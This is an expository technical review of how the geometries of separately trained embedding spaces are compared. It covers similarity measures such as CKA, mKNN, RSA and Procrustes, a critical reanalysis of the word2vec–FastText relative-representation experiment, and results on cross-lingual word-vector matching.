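# Whether separately trained language models and embedding spaces share one geometry

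## How vector representations are compared

A neural network computes with numbers, so a word, sentence or photograph must be represented as a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector that represents an item is its embedding, and the space in which a model's embeddings and internal states lie is its latent space. A language model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer of the network. The models studied in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) have embeddings of between 512 and 2,560 numbers.

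A single number in a vector usually means little by itself. The meaning lies in how vectors are positioned relative to each other. A good text model places texts with similar content close together and unrelated ones further apart. Researchers have asked whether networks trained separately, on different data and with different designs, end up with the same arrangement. Some experiments find a close match and others only a rough one, partly because experimenters define and score a match differently.

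### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code, on images of handwritten digits. The code had only two numbers, so every image became a point on a plane. When they trained the same network again several times from scratch, each run gave nearly the same pattern of points, but rotated or flipped, so the coordinates changed while the distances between points stayed roughly the same.

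Each layer of a network multiplies the incoming vector by a table of weights. Applying a rotation (here, any map that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections) to all the vectors and the opposite rotation to the weights leaves the output unchanged, because the two changes cancel. Many versions of the network are therefore equally good, and the random starting weights determine which one training reaches.

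In this example, four words have invented coordinates in two spaces. The second space is the first rotated by about 53 degrees, which moves each point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

| Word | First space | Second space |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| dog | (4, 3) | (0, 5) |
| car | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |
| lorry | (−3, 4) | (−5, 0) |

Every pair of coordinates has changed. The cosine similarity has not. It is the usual score for how nearly two vectors point the same way:

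cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. For cat and dog, the score is (5×4 + 0×3)/(5×5) = 0.8 in the first space and (3×0 + 4×5)/(5×5) = 0.8 in the second. The other five pairs also have the same scores in both spaces: 0.8 for car and lorry, 0.6 for dog and car, 0 for cat and car and for dog and lorry, and −0.6 for cat and lorry.

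Directly comparing word vectors across the two spaces gives meaningless results. The two vectors for each word have a cosine of only 0.6, and the vector for "car" in the first space is identical to the vector for "dog" in the second.

Real models behave much like this. Jha and colleagues ran the same texts through five models, all with 768 numbers per embedding, and computed the raw cosine between each pair of models' embeddings of the same text. For seven of the ten pairs of models, the average was between −0.03 and 0.04, which is effectively no similarity. The other three pairs, among GTE, Stella and E5, averaged between 0.38 and 0.68. These three models all build on BERT, an older language model, and this common starting point would explain why their coordinates partly agree.

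### What "the same geometry" can mean

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the general idea as convergence to one representation "up to some transform", and says this can be formalized in various ways. Whether two representations count as the same can depend on which transforms are allowed.

Under the strictest standard, two models share a geometry only if they give every item the same coordinates. Even two training runs of the same network fail this standard, and it can't be applied when one model's vectors have 512 dimensions and the other's have 2,560.

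Under a looser standard, two spaces are the same if rotating one and scaling it by a single factor produces the other. These operations preserve all angles and the ratios between distances. The two spaces in the table above are the same in this sense.

A still looser standard treats two spaces as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other. Such a map is any combination of rotating, stretching and shearing that can be undone. It can stretch some directions more than others, so it can change angles. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart and have a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Stretching the second axis threefold turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 3), which are about 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32.

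The last standard requires only that each item have the same nearest neighbours in both spaces, regardless of coordinates, angles and distances. It ranks lowest because it requires so little numerical agreement, but two spaces can meet the linear standard without meeting this one. Applying the threefold stretch to the four words moves dog to (4, 9) and car to (0, 15). Dog then has a cosine of 0.91 with car and only 0.41 with cat, so its nearest neighbour is no longer cat. Conversely, a curved distortion can preserve every item's nearest neighbours even though no linear map would undo it.

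Adding one constant vector to every point shifts the whole cloud, which keeps all distances but changes the angles between vectors. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and adding (1, 1) to both raises it to 0.8. Many measures therefore start by centring the data, which means subtracting the average vector. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys several dozen measures and lists which of these transformations leave each measure's score unchanged.

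Researchers have disagreed about whether to allow only rotations or all invertible linear maps. The argument for allowing all invertible linear maps is that the next layer's weights can cancel a stretch just as they can cancel a rotation, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) raised two objections in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*.

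A measure that ignores invertible linear maps provably gives every model the same score if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the test has items and no item's vector is a linear combination of the others. Under those conditions, some invertible linear map carries the items' vectors exactly onto any other such set. In two dimensions, for example, a linear map can send any two word vectors that do not lie on one line through the origin to any other two such vectors. The same would apply to a model with 2,560-dimensional embeddings tested on 1,000 texts.

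The other objection to measures that ignore every linear map is that stretching the data changes the course of training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the data vary most. Rotating the data has no such effect, provided the random starting weights favour no direction. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different random starts shared their directions of largest variation, and a measure that ignores every linear map discards that information. For most purposes it is therefore better to ignore only rotation and scale, though a linear fit is still a fair test of whether two models hold the same information.

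### Measures that match items across the two spaces

Some measures compare an item's vector in one space with the same item's vector in the other. They need common coordinates, and the usual way to get them is the Procrustes rotation. Let X and Y be two tables with one row per item, in the same order. The Procrustes rotation is the Q that achieves

min ‖XQ − Y‖, taken over all rotations Q

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The minimum has an exact solution, and whatever distance remains measures the mismatch. If both tables first have their size scaled to 1, the squared distance runs from 0 to 2, as *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) points out. The score then ignores rotation and scale but not stretching. After the rotation one can also take the average cosine between each item and its counterpart.

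Mean reciprocal rank replaces closeness with a search. For each item, one sorts all the vectors of the second space by their cosine to the item's vector from the first space, and notes the position r at which the item itself turns up:

MRR = average of 1/r over all items

Mean reciprocal rank gives each word a score of 1 if its counterpart is the closest vector, 1/2 if it is second closest and 1/3 if it is third, then averages the scores. It depends only on this ranking, not on the distances themselves. When the four words are compared without undoing the rotation, their counterparts rank 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the mean reciprocal rank is 0.54.

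### Measures that compare relations inside each space

Another family of methods works out how the items relate to each other within each space, then compares the two sets of relations. These methods need no common coordinates, so the models can differ in dimension or even in the kind of data they take.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, or mKNN, uses neighbour lists. With N(i) for the k nearest neighbours of item i in one space and N′(i) for those in the other,

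mKNN = average of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k over all items

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. Jaccard overlap divides instead by the number of items that appear in either list, |N(i) ∪ N′(i)|. It gives lower figures for the same data: lists that share half their members have a Jaccard overlap of one third. Moschella and colleagues use a variant that looks up both lists around the vector from the first space, which again presupposes common coordinates. All these scores ignore the order of the neighbours and their distances.

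mKNN scores also depend on the gallery, the set of items searched for neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that mKNN necessarily rises to 1 as k, the number of neighbours, approaches n, the number of items in the gallery, and that unrelated spaces score about k/n by chance. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance score is just under 0.01.

Neighbour lists capture only local structure, so *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that compares the overall structure of two spaces. In each space, it connects all n items into one network using the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, then calculates the share of links that the two networks have in common. A stricter version gives less credit to a shared link the more its length differs between the spaces. The same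 adjustment can be applied to mKNN to distinguish spaces that share only neighbours from those that also share distances.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, takes in all pairs. One lists the distances between every two items in each space and correlates the lists:

RSA = ρ(D, D′)

Spearman's rank correlation, a common choice for ρ, depends only on the order of the distances, not their size (*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, 2026). The score runs from −1 to 1.

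Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works with dot products instead of distances. For centred tables X and Y, its standard linear form is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between two tables, one for each space, that list the dot products of all pairs of items. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation, shift and overall scale. According to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), representational similarity analysis (RSA) with an extra centring step is equivalent to CKA.

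CKA counts every pair, including pairs whose relation hardly matters. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, preferred mKNN for this reason. In their example, two models may differ on exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are without differing on anything important. They also admit that CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their early trials, so the choice of measure directly affects their result.

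The table below shows how much the measures can disagree on the four words. The turned copy is the second space from the earlier example, and the stretched copy has its second axis multiplied by three. The neighbour measure uses cosine with k = 2, while RSA and the linking network use straight-line distance.

| Measure | Turned copy | Stretched copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw cosine of a word with itself | 0.60 | 0.95 |
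| Mean reciprocal rank, raw | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| mKNN | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RSA (rank correlation) | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 is perfect) | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The two raw scores wrongly rank the stretched copy above the turned copy, which is geometrically identical to the original. The relational measures give the stretched copy scores ranging from 0.62 to a perfect 1.00, so a high score on one measure is weak evidence about the score on another. Scores also need to be compared with what chance would produce. With only four words and k = 2, unrelated spaces would average an mKNN of 0.67. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call such a chance score the null baseline. They calibrate each measure by rescaling it so that chance agreement counts as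 zero.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's vectors, which none of these scores does. The method is to feed the internal vectors of one model into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connecting layer, and measure how much performance drops. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) illustrates the difference with an example in which adding 1,000 random, useless coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, although a connecting layer can discard them.

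### Three claims about agreement

Most of these tools are older than the current debate. Neuroscientists introduced RSA in 2008 to compare patterns of brain activity, and work on comparing artificial networks goes back at least to 2000. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google used similarities between the word vectors of different languages for translation. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched image networks together in 2015, and CKA followed in 2019. Huh and colleagues drew on this work in 2024 in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

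That sentence runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that text models agree with each other. Jha and colleagues argue for a strong form of this claim, that models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective come so close to a common latent space that it is possible to learn to translate between them without any matched pairs of texts. Even if this is right, it might not reveal anything about reality beyond text, since models that learn from similar writing could share a geometry that comes from the writing itself.

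A stronger claim is that text models and image models have similar representations. Testing this requires a cross-modal comparison with paired data, because a text model cannot process a photograph. Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia pictures and their captions to test whether captions that are close together in the language model belong to pictures that are close together in the image model. Koepke and colleagues dispute the conclusion that the representations are similar. Their evidence suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail.

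The remaining claim is that agreement grows as models become more capable. Testing it requires a series of models of varying capability and a measure that does not inherently give larger networks higher scores. A rising trend does not show that agreement is high, because agreement can increase with every generation of models while most nearest neighbours still differ. Agreement can also be high among both weak and strong models without any trend.

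## Word2vec and FastText compared through shared reference words

Word2vec and FastText are programs that read a large body of text and produce one vector for each word, which stays the same in every sentence. They are much simpler than today's language models. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues picked 300 words that occur in both vocabularies, described each word by its similarity to each of the 300, and checked whether the two programs' descriptions matched. This let them compare the two spaces without looking for a rotation that would align one with the other.

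### Anchors and relative representations

Moschella and colleagues call the reference items anchors. For anchors a₁ to a_K, the relative representation of an item x is the list of its cosine similarities to them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_K))

Suppose cat and car are the anchors among the four words with invented coordinates. In the first space, dog has a cosine of 0.8 with cat and 0.6 with car, so its relative representation is (0.8, 0.6). Rotating the space changes dog's raw coordinates from (4, 3) to (0, 5) but leaves its relative representation the same. Lorry's relative representation is (−0.6, 0.8) in both spaces.

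The list has one number per anchor, whatever the dimension of the original vectors, so models of different sizes can be compared. If the two models take different kinds of input, the anchors must be matched pairs, called parallel anchors, such as a review in English and its Spanish translation.

The invariance follows directly from the formula for the cosine. If Q is a rotation and c a positive number, then

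cos(cQx, cQa) = c²(Qx)·(Qa) / (c‖Qx‖ · c‖Qa‖) = x·a / (‖x‖‖a‖) = cos(x, a)

The factors of c cancel, and a rotation preserves dot products and lengths. The factors also cancel when each vector has its own scale factor, so relative representations do not depend on the lengths of vectors.

The method is not invariant to shifts, because adding the same vector to every point changes the angles between the vectors. A large enough shift pushes every cosine towards 1. Moschella and colleagues reply that neural networks commonly contain normalization steps that centre their internal vectors. That may hold for many networks, but a finished table of word vectors goes through no such step, and the paper doesn't report centring them. This omission matters for one of the experiment's three scores.

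### The assumption about angles

The method assumes that changing the random starting weights, the order of the data or the training settings alters a network's space only by a map that preserves angles. If so, two training runs yield identical relative representations.

The abstract limits this observation to networks with "the same data and modeling choices". But the two sets of vectors in the word experiment come from different programs and different texts. For this case, Moschella and colleagues require only that the models learn from a similar phenomenon, such as two samples of English. The derivation doesn't guarantee that angles stay the same when the text changes, so the experiment tests the assumption that they do.

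The same group later stated the assumption more cautiously. The original paper said that angles are preserved, but Moschella's doctoral thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), describes them as "often preserved" and drops the assumption in a later chapter. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) reports that when pretrained networks were compared on pictures of clothing, no single class of transformation connected all the spaces. Maiorca adds that one cannot predict whether two given models will be similar enough for the method to work. Researchers therefore have to measure whether angles are preserved separately for each pair of models.

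### How different the two programs are

The paper does not name the vector files it used or the texts they were trained on, saying only that the texts differed. The files may have been public releases. According to a lecture handout by Barrón-Cedeño (2024), Google's word2vec vectors were trained on news, while FastText has versions trained on Wikipedia and on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Moschella and colleagues chose 300 anchors to match the dimension of the original vectors, but both FastText versions have 300 dimensions, so we cannot tell from this which one they used.

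Word2vec learns word vectors through one of two prediction tasks. Skip-gram uses a word's vector to predict the words around it, and continuous bag of words (CBOW) uses the surrounding words to predict the one in the middle. Training usually contrasts each true combination with a few random words, called negatives. FastText uses the same tasks but builds a word's vector partly from vectors for short sequences of letters, so words with similar spellings share some of these vectors. Tomas Mikolov helped develop both methods.

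FastText's *Wiki word vectors* come from skip-gram with default settings. Its *Word vectors for 157 languages* come from a version of CBOW that accounts for word position, with five-letter sequences, a window of five words and ten negative samples. Whichever release Moschella and colleagues used, word2vec and fastText have closely related objectives that share a target, pointwise mutual information (the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts).

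The experiment therefore compares models that were trained on different text and treat spelling differently, but learn in almost the same way. A match between word2vec and FastText is good evidence that one family of algorithms produces similar results from different samples of English, but much weaker evidence that dissimilar models would also match.

### The results

Moschella and colleagues sampled about 20,000 random words from the shared vocabulary and converted each space to relative representations using 300 random anchors. They computed three scores: the Jaccard overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in each space, the mean reciprocal rank of each word's counterpart, and the average cosine between a word's two vectors. They repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, and the scores varied by at most about 0.01.

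| Vectors and direction | Jaccard overlap | Mean reciprocal rank | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, either direction | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Relative, FastText to word2vec | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Relative, word2vec to FastText | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the easiest of these to interpret. A word scores 1 if its closest match is its own counterpart and at most 1/2 otherwise, so an average of 0.94 means that at least 88% of words had their counterpart as the closest match among some 20,000 candidates. In the opposite direction, at least 96% did.

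The paper misreads the Jaccard score. It takes 0.34 to mean that word neighbourhoods are "matched exactly 34% of the time". The score is an average of partial overlaps. Two lists of ten words that share s words contain 20 − s different words between them, so

Jaccard = s / (20 − s)

If two ten-word lists share five words, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. A score of 0.34 therefore corresponds to about five shared neighbours out of ten, and 0.39 to between five and six. These figures assume that the overlap is similar from word to word. If it varied a great deal, an average score of 0.34 could come from fewer shared words, down to an average of 3.4 if about a third of the lists matched perfectly and the others not at all. Maiorca's thesis corrects the wording to neighbourhoods that overlap by 34% on average, but 34% is a share of all the words in either list, and the share of each list is closer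 to half.

Even five shared neighbours out of ten may be an overestimate, because the formula in the paper's appendix counts each word as its own nearest neighbour. The mean reciprocal rank shows that the word nearly always appears in the other space's list too. Excluding that match, about four of the nine true neighbours appear in both lists.

The two directions give different scores because this version of the Jaccard overlap finds both neighbour lists by searching around the word's vector from the source space. From FastText to word2vec, both searches start from the word's FastText description, and in the opposite direction both start from its word2vec description. These descriptions differ slightly, so the searches find slightly different neighbours. A symmetric measure would search around the word's own vector in each space and give the same score in both directions. Maiorca's thesis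 defines the overlap this way, so its definition cannot have produced the two different scores.

This choice of query also explains the zeros for the raw vectors. The zeros confirm that the coordinates are arbitrary, as in the four-word example, but they don't measure how much the raw spaces agree in their internal structure. Measuring that would require a symmetric comparison of neighbours within each raw space, or a Procrustes rotation fitted on the same 300 words, and the paper gives neither for the word vectors.

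Moschella and colleagues attribute the mismatched neighbours to differences in meaning between the two spaces, but random variation in training could also cause mismatches. Training word2vec twice on the same text and comparing the runs would show how much overlap to expect when the meanings are the same, but Moschella and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Whether the method creates the agreement

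Relative representations may produce the similarity they are supposed to detect, because the experimenter supplies 300 correct word pairs before the comparison starts and the method removes all differences in rotation and vector length.

Removing those differences cannot by itself make unrelated spaces agree, because a random set of points stays random when rotated. But the cosine score can be high for a reason other than agreement between the spaces.

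Suppose that two spaces have nothing in common, and that in each of them the cosines between words and anchors have mean m and standard deviation s. A word's relative representation is then a list of numbers scattered around m, and its counterpart in the other space is an independent list scattered around the same m. When there are many anchors, the average product of matching entries approaches m × m, and the average square of the entries in either list approaches m² + s². The cosine between the two lists is therefore

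cos(r, r′) ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

For m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, this is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. The two lists point in nearly the same direction only because all their entries are positive and about the same size. With m = 0.25 and s = 0.1, the result is 0.86, the same as the score for word2vec and FastText. With m = 0, the result is zero.

Real agreement adds a second term. If the scatter around the mean has correlation ρ across the two spaces, the formula becomes

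cos(r, r′) ≈ (m² + ρs²) / (m² + s²)

A cosine of 0.86 could therefore come from well-centred spaces with a correlation of 0.86, or from unrelated spaces whose average cosine is about 2.5 times the spread. Moschella and colleagues don't report the average (m) or the spread (s) for the word vectors. They also don't report centring the vectors, so there is no reason to assume that m is zero. Without this information, the cosine score is not evidence of a shared geometry.

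The scores based on ranking avoid the problem because the term m² raises a word's cosine with its counterpart and with every other candidate by about the same amount. The order of the candidates therefore depends on the scatter. In unrelated spaces, a word's counterpart is equally likely to take any of 20,000 positions, so the expected reciprocal rank is about 0.0005, and the expected Jaccard overlap is even lower. Scores of 0.94 and 0.34 are far above chance.

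The supplied pairs can't account for these scores either. The 300 anchors are 1.5% of the 20,000 words, so even if all of them were test words and matched perfectly, they would add at most 0.015 to the mean reciprocal rank. The other words have to match through their similarities to the anchors, and if the spaces were unrelated, a word's similarities in one would give no information about its similarities in the other.

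Mean reciprocal rank can be high even when the two spaces agree fairly loosely. In the idealized case with m = 0, chance correlations between lists of 300 numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the largest among 20,000 candidates is around 0.23, so a true correlation of only 0.35 would almost always put the right word first. Real words are harder to tell apart because near-synonyms have similar lists. Matching a word to its counterpart is still easier than reproducing its neighbourhood, which is why nearly all words can be matched while only about half of their neighbours agree.

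A simple control would be to shuffle the anchors in one space, so that "cat" in word2vec's list might line up with "Tuesday" in FastText's. The ranking scores should then drop sharply, and any remaining cosine would be the artefact. The paper on word2vec and FastText reports no such test. *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters* (2026) includes one for networks that predict the motion of physical systems. With mismatched anchors, the alignment was near zero for every number of anchors tried. That paper's score is a correlation, which subtracts the mean and so removes m. The result supports the method in general, but it does not measure how much of the 0.86 for word vectors is artefact.

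### Fewer anchors, and anchors found by search

A follow-up with far fewer known pairs gives better evidence. In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) repeated the word experiment with 15 anchors, then tried to find another 285 automatically. They shuffled the vocabularies so that only the 15 pairs linked the two spaces. They picked the 285 anchor words at random in one space and started with 285 random vectors in the other.

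Their procedure then repeated two steps 250 times. First, it used the Sinkhorn algorithm to estimate which words in the two spaces corresponded, given the current anchors. It then adjusted the unknown anchor vectors to reduce the differences between the matched words' relative representations. Finally, after all the repetitions, it replaced each adjusted vector with the nearest real word vector.

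The table shows these results alongside those of the original paper, which also tested other ways of choosing anchors and ran the same comparison on 20,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The image models are two vision transformers, with 768 and 384 dimensions. When a cell has two numbers, each is for one direction.

| Data and anchors | Jaccard overlap | Mean reciprocal rank | Cosine | Source |
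|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, 300 random | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.86 | Moschella and colleagues |
| Words, chosen to lie far apart | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.81, 0.83 | Moschella and colleagues |
| Words, 15 random | 0.06 | 0.11, 0.15 | 0.85 | Cannistraci and colleagues |
| Words, 15 known and 285 found | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.94 | Cannistraci and colleagues |
| Images, 500 random | 0.11 | 0.27, 0.30 | 0.97 | Moschella and colleagues |
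| Images, 15 random | 0.03 | 0.03, 0.04 | 0.97, 0.96 | Cannistraci and colleagues |

The cosine column behaves as the artefact formula predicts. Cutting the anchors from 300 to 15 eliminates most of the word matching, because 15 similarities are too few to tell 20,000 words apart, yet the cosine only falls from 0.86 to 0.85. The image models have the highest cosine with random anchors and the poorest matching. Choosing word anchors that lie far apart, which should lower the average similarity m, lowers the cosine, while the neighbour overlap stays the same or rises slightly.

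The search for new anchors is the strongest argument against the objection that the experimenter supplies the answer. Cannistraci and colleagues gave their procedure 15 correct pairs, and by the end the top match for nearly every word was its true counterpart. If the two spaces were unrelated, the procedure would have had no consistent set of 285 further anchors to find.

In their results, the same word2vec and FastText vectors give a Jaccard overlap of 0.06, 0.34 or 0.52 depending on the anchors, so 0.34 is not a fixed measure of how similar the two spaces are. The anchors found by search did better than the true word pairs, probably because the search selects whichever anchors make the two spaces fit and so can correct for some stretching between them, which random anchors cannot do.

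The choice of anchors matters because relative representations change the geometry they describe. If every vector has length 1 and the table A holds one anchor per row, then r(x) = Ax, and the dot product of two relative representations is

r(x)·r(y) = xᵀ(AᵀA)y

The conversion gives some directions more weight than others, depending on how the reference words are distributed. Maiorca reports that the similarities between words before and after the conversion have a correlation of 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for word2vec. The overlap of 0.34 is therefore measured between two somewhat distorted spaces. The distortion may even increase the overlap, since it tends to emphasize the directions in which the data vary most, and Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starts share those directions.

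In practice, converting to relative representations lowers performance only slightly. Image classifiers trained on them scored 97.9 out of 100 on handwritten digits, compared with 98.0 for classifiers trained on ordinary representations. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 kinds of object, the scores were 66.7 and 68.9. The group mainly used the method to join parts of separately trained networks without further training.

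The image models matched poorly, so the results for words may not generalize. Their Jaccard overlap of 0.11 corresponds to about two shared neighbours out of ten, even though both networks had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test may explain part of the difference, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Each of the 20,000 photographs therefore has about 2,000 others in its class, and telling one photograph of a frog from another requires finer distinctions than telling apart most English words.

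In another appendix test, Moschella and colleagues grouped nearby word vectors into clusters before comparing the two spaces. Their distance score, which is lower when the spaces are more alike, fell from 3.30 for raw vectors to 1.24 for relative ones and to 1.02 with the coarsest clusters. The last improvement loses detail, because clustering removes fine distinctions on which the spaces might differ.

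### Similarity to a good model and accuracy

Moschella and colleagues also tested whether better models have more similar spaces. They trained one accurate reference model and about 2,000 others with different designs and settings to sort the scientific papers in Cora, a citation network, into seven subjects. They used the same 300 anchors to compute relative representations for every model, then measured the average cosine between each model's representations and the reference model's. More accurate models tended to be more similar to the reference. The mean correlation between accuracy and similarity was 0.955, after they excluded models whose accuracy never reached 0.5.

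The correlation is an average over models, so it appears to reflect how accuracy and similarity rise together while a single model trains. Any two quantities that improve during training would correlate this way. The reference model also trained for 500 passes through the data and the others for 10, 30 or 50, so similarity to the reference partly measures training progress. The result fits the claim that agreement grows with ability, but it comes from small models on one task and uses the cosine score, which is the score most susceptible to the artefact.

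### Later versions of the method

Much of the later work extends the range of differences that the method ignores. *Relative Representations: Topological and Geometric Perspectives*, a 2024 workshop paper, adds a normalization step so that stretching individual coordinates by different amounts, or reordering them, no longer affects the result. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) replaces the cosine with a product computed after whitening, which rescales the data to vary equally in all directions. This is meant to handle shifts and general linear distortions, where plain cosines fail. However, whitening discards information about which directions vary most, which is a drawback when the method is used as evidence of shared geometry. Kornblith and colleagues identified the same drawback in measures that ignore every linear map.

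Similar relative representations are also weaker evidence of a shared geometry when the anchors are learned. *ReLATE* (2026) places adjustable anchors in the spaces of an image model and a text model, leaves both models unchanged, and trains the two sets of anchors together until matching pictures and captions have similar relative representations. This is a sensible way to build a system that searches pictures by text, but the resulting similarity is partly a product of the training. A high score on the training pairs would therefore not show that the two models already had a common geometry. Evidence for that would have to come from pairs that were not used to fit the anchors, compared with what the same procedure achieves on unrelated spaces.

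## Word vectors that fail to match

Researchers had argued for years about whether separately trained word vectors form spaces with the same shape before Moschella and colleagues compared word2vec and FastText in 2022. The argument grew out of work on translation. If the English and Spanish spaces have the same arrangement, a program can learn to map one onto the other and use the mapping to build a bilingual dictionary. The dictionary's accuracy indicates how well the spaces match.

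### Matching with a dictionary

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained CBOW vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech text. They translated the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language with Google Translate and looked for the table of weights W that achieves

min Σ ‖Wxᵢ − zᵢ‖²

where xᵢ is the vector of a source word and zᵢ the vector of its translation. To translate a new word, the program multiplies its vector by W and picks the target word with the highest cosine to the result.

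On the next 1,000 most frequent words, the program's first answer was right for 33% of words from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Matching words by their spelling got 13% and 5%. With several billion words of news text, accuracy from English to Spanish rose to 53%, and the right word was among the top five answers 75% of the time. These figures underestimate accuracy because synonyms counted as errors. The paper's abstract gives almost 90% for the top five, but that figure covers only about half the words, those whose mapped vectors landed closest to a Spanish word.

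Mikolov and colleagues attributed the similarity to concepts that all languages share, such as a cat being smaller than a dog. Their result does not show that the two geometries are the same, because W could be any linear map. The best map from English to Spanish turned vectors of 800 numbers into vectors of 200, which no rotation can do.

### Matching without a dictionary

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) did not use the 5,000 word pairs. They also kept W close to a rotation, because Chao Xing and colleagues had found in 2015 that this made translations more accurate. That finding is evidence that the two spaces share angles. A restricted map cannot fit the training pairs better than an unrestricted one, so if it translates new words better, the unrestricted map's extra freedom was mostly fitting noise.

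Their method starts with two networks trained against each other. One is the map W. The other, called the discriminator, learns to classify vectors as either mapped source words or real target words, while W is adjusted to make it fail. If it does no better than chance, the two clouds of points overlap. The program then collects frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two spaces, treats them as a dictionary and computes the Procrustes rotation from them. Finally, it chooses translations with a corrected similarity score:

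CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between the mapped word and its ten nearest words in the target language, and r(y) is the same in the other direction. The correction penalizes "hubs", words that lie close to many others.

The table gives the percentage of 1,500 test words for which the first answer, out of 200,000 candidates, was correct.

| From English to | With 5,000 word pairs | Without any pairs |
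|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 |

This is stronger evidence than the 2013 result, because a search with no word pairs can only succeed if the two sets of vectors have similar shapes. However, all these vectors were trained with fastText on Wikipedia, whose language editions cover much the same subjects. For English and Italian, a map fitted on known pairs correctly translated 63.7% of words with Wikipedia vectors, but 44.9% with older CBOW vectors trained on general web pages. Conneau and colleagues attribute about two percentage points of that difference to the algorithm and most of it to the text.

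### Where matching collapsed

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) directly tested the assumption that word vectors in different languages form the same shape. They drew one graph linking English words to their nearest neighbours and another for the words' translations, then checked whether the two were isomorphic, meaning connected in the same way. The graphs for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations were not isomorphic. With Spanish, only one of ten random samples of frequent nouns produced isomorphic graphs.

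They concluded that word spaces are "far from isomorphic", but their test is very strict. If each of ten words keeps its nearest neighbour with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, all ten keep theirs in only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of samples. Two spaces could therefore agree on most nearest neighbours and still pass only about one time in ten.

They also proposed a graded measure. Each graph has a Laplacian, a table that combines the number of links each word has with a record of which words are linked. Its eigenvalues, written λ, summarize the overall shape of the graph. The measure adds up the squared differences between the largest eigenvalues of the two graphs:

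Δ = Σ (λᵢ − λ′ᵢ)²

A low Δ means the graphs are similar. The middle columns of the next table give the percentage of correct translations, first with Conneau and colleagues' method and then with a rotation fitted on words spelled the same in both languages.

| Language pair | No word pairs | Identically spelled words | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
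| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |

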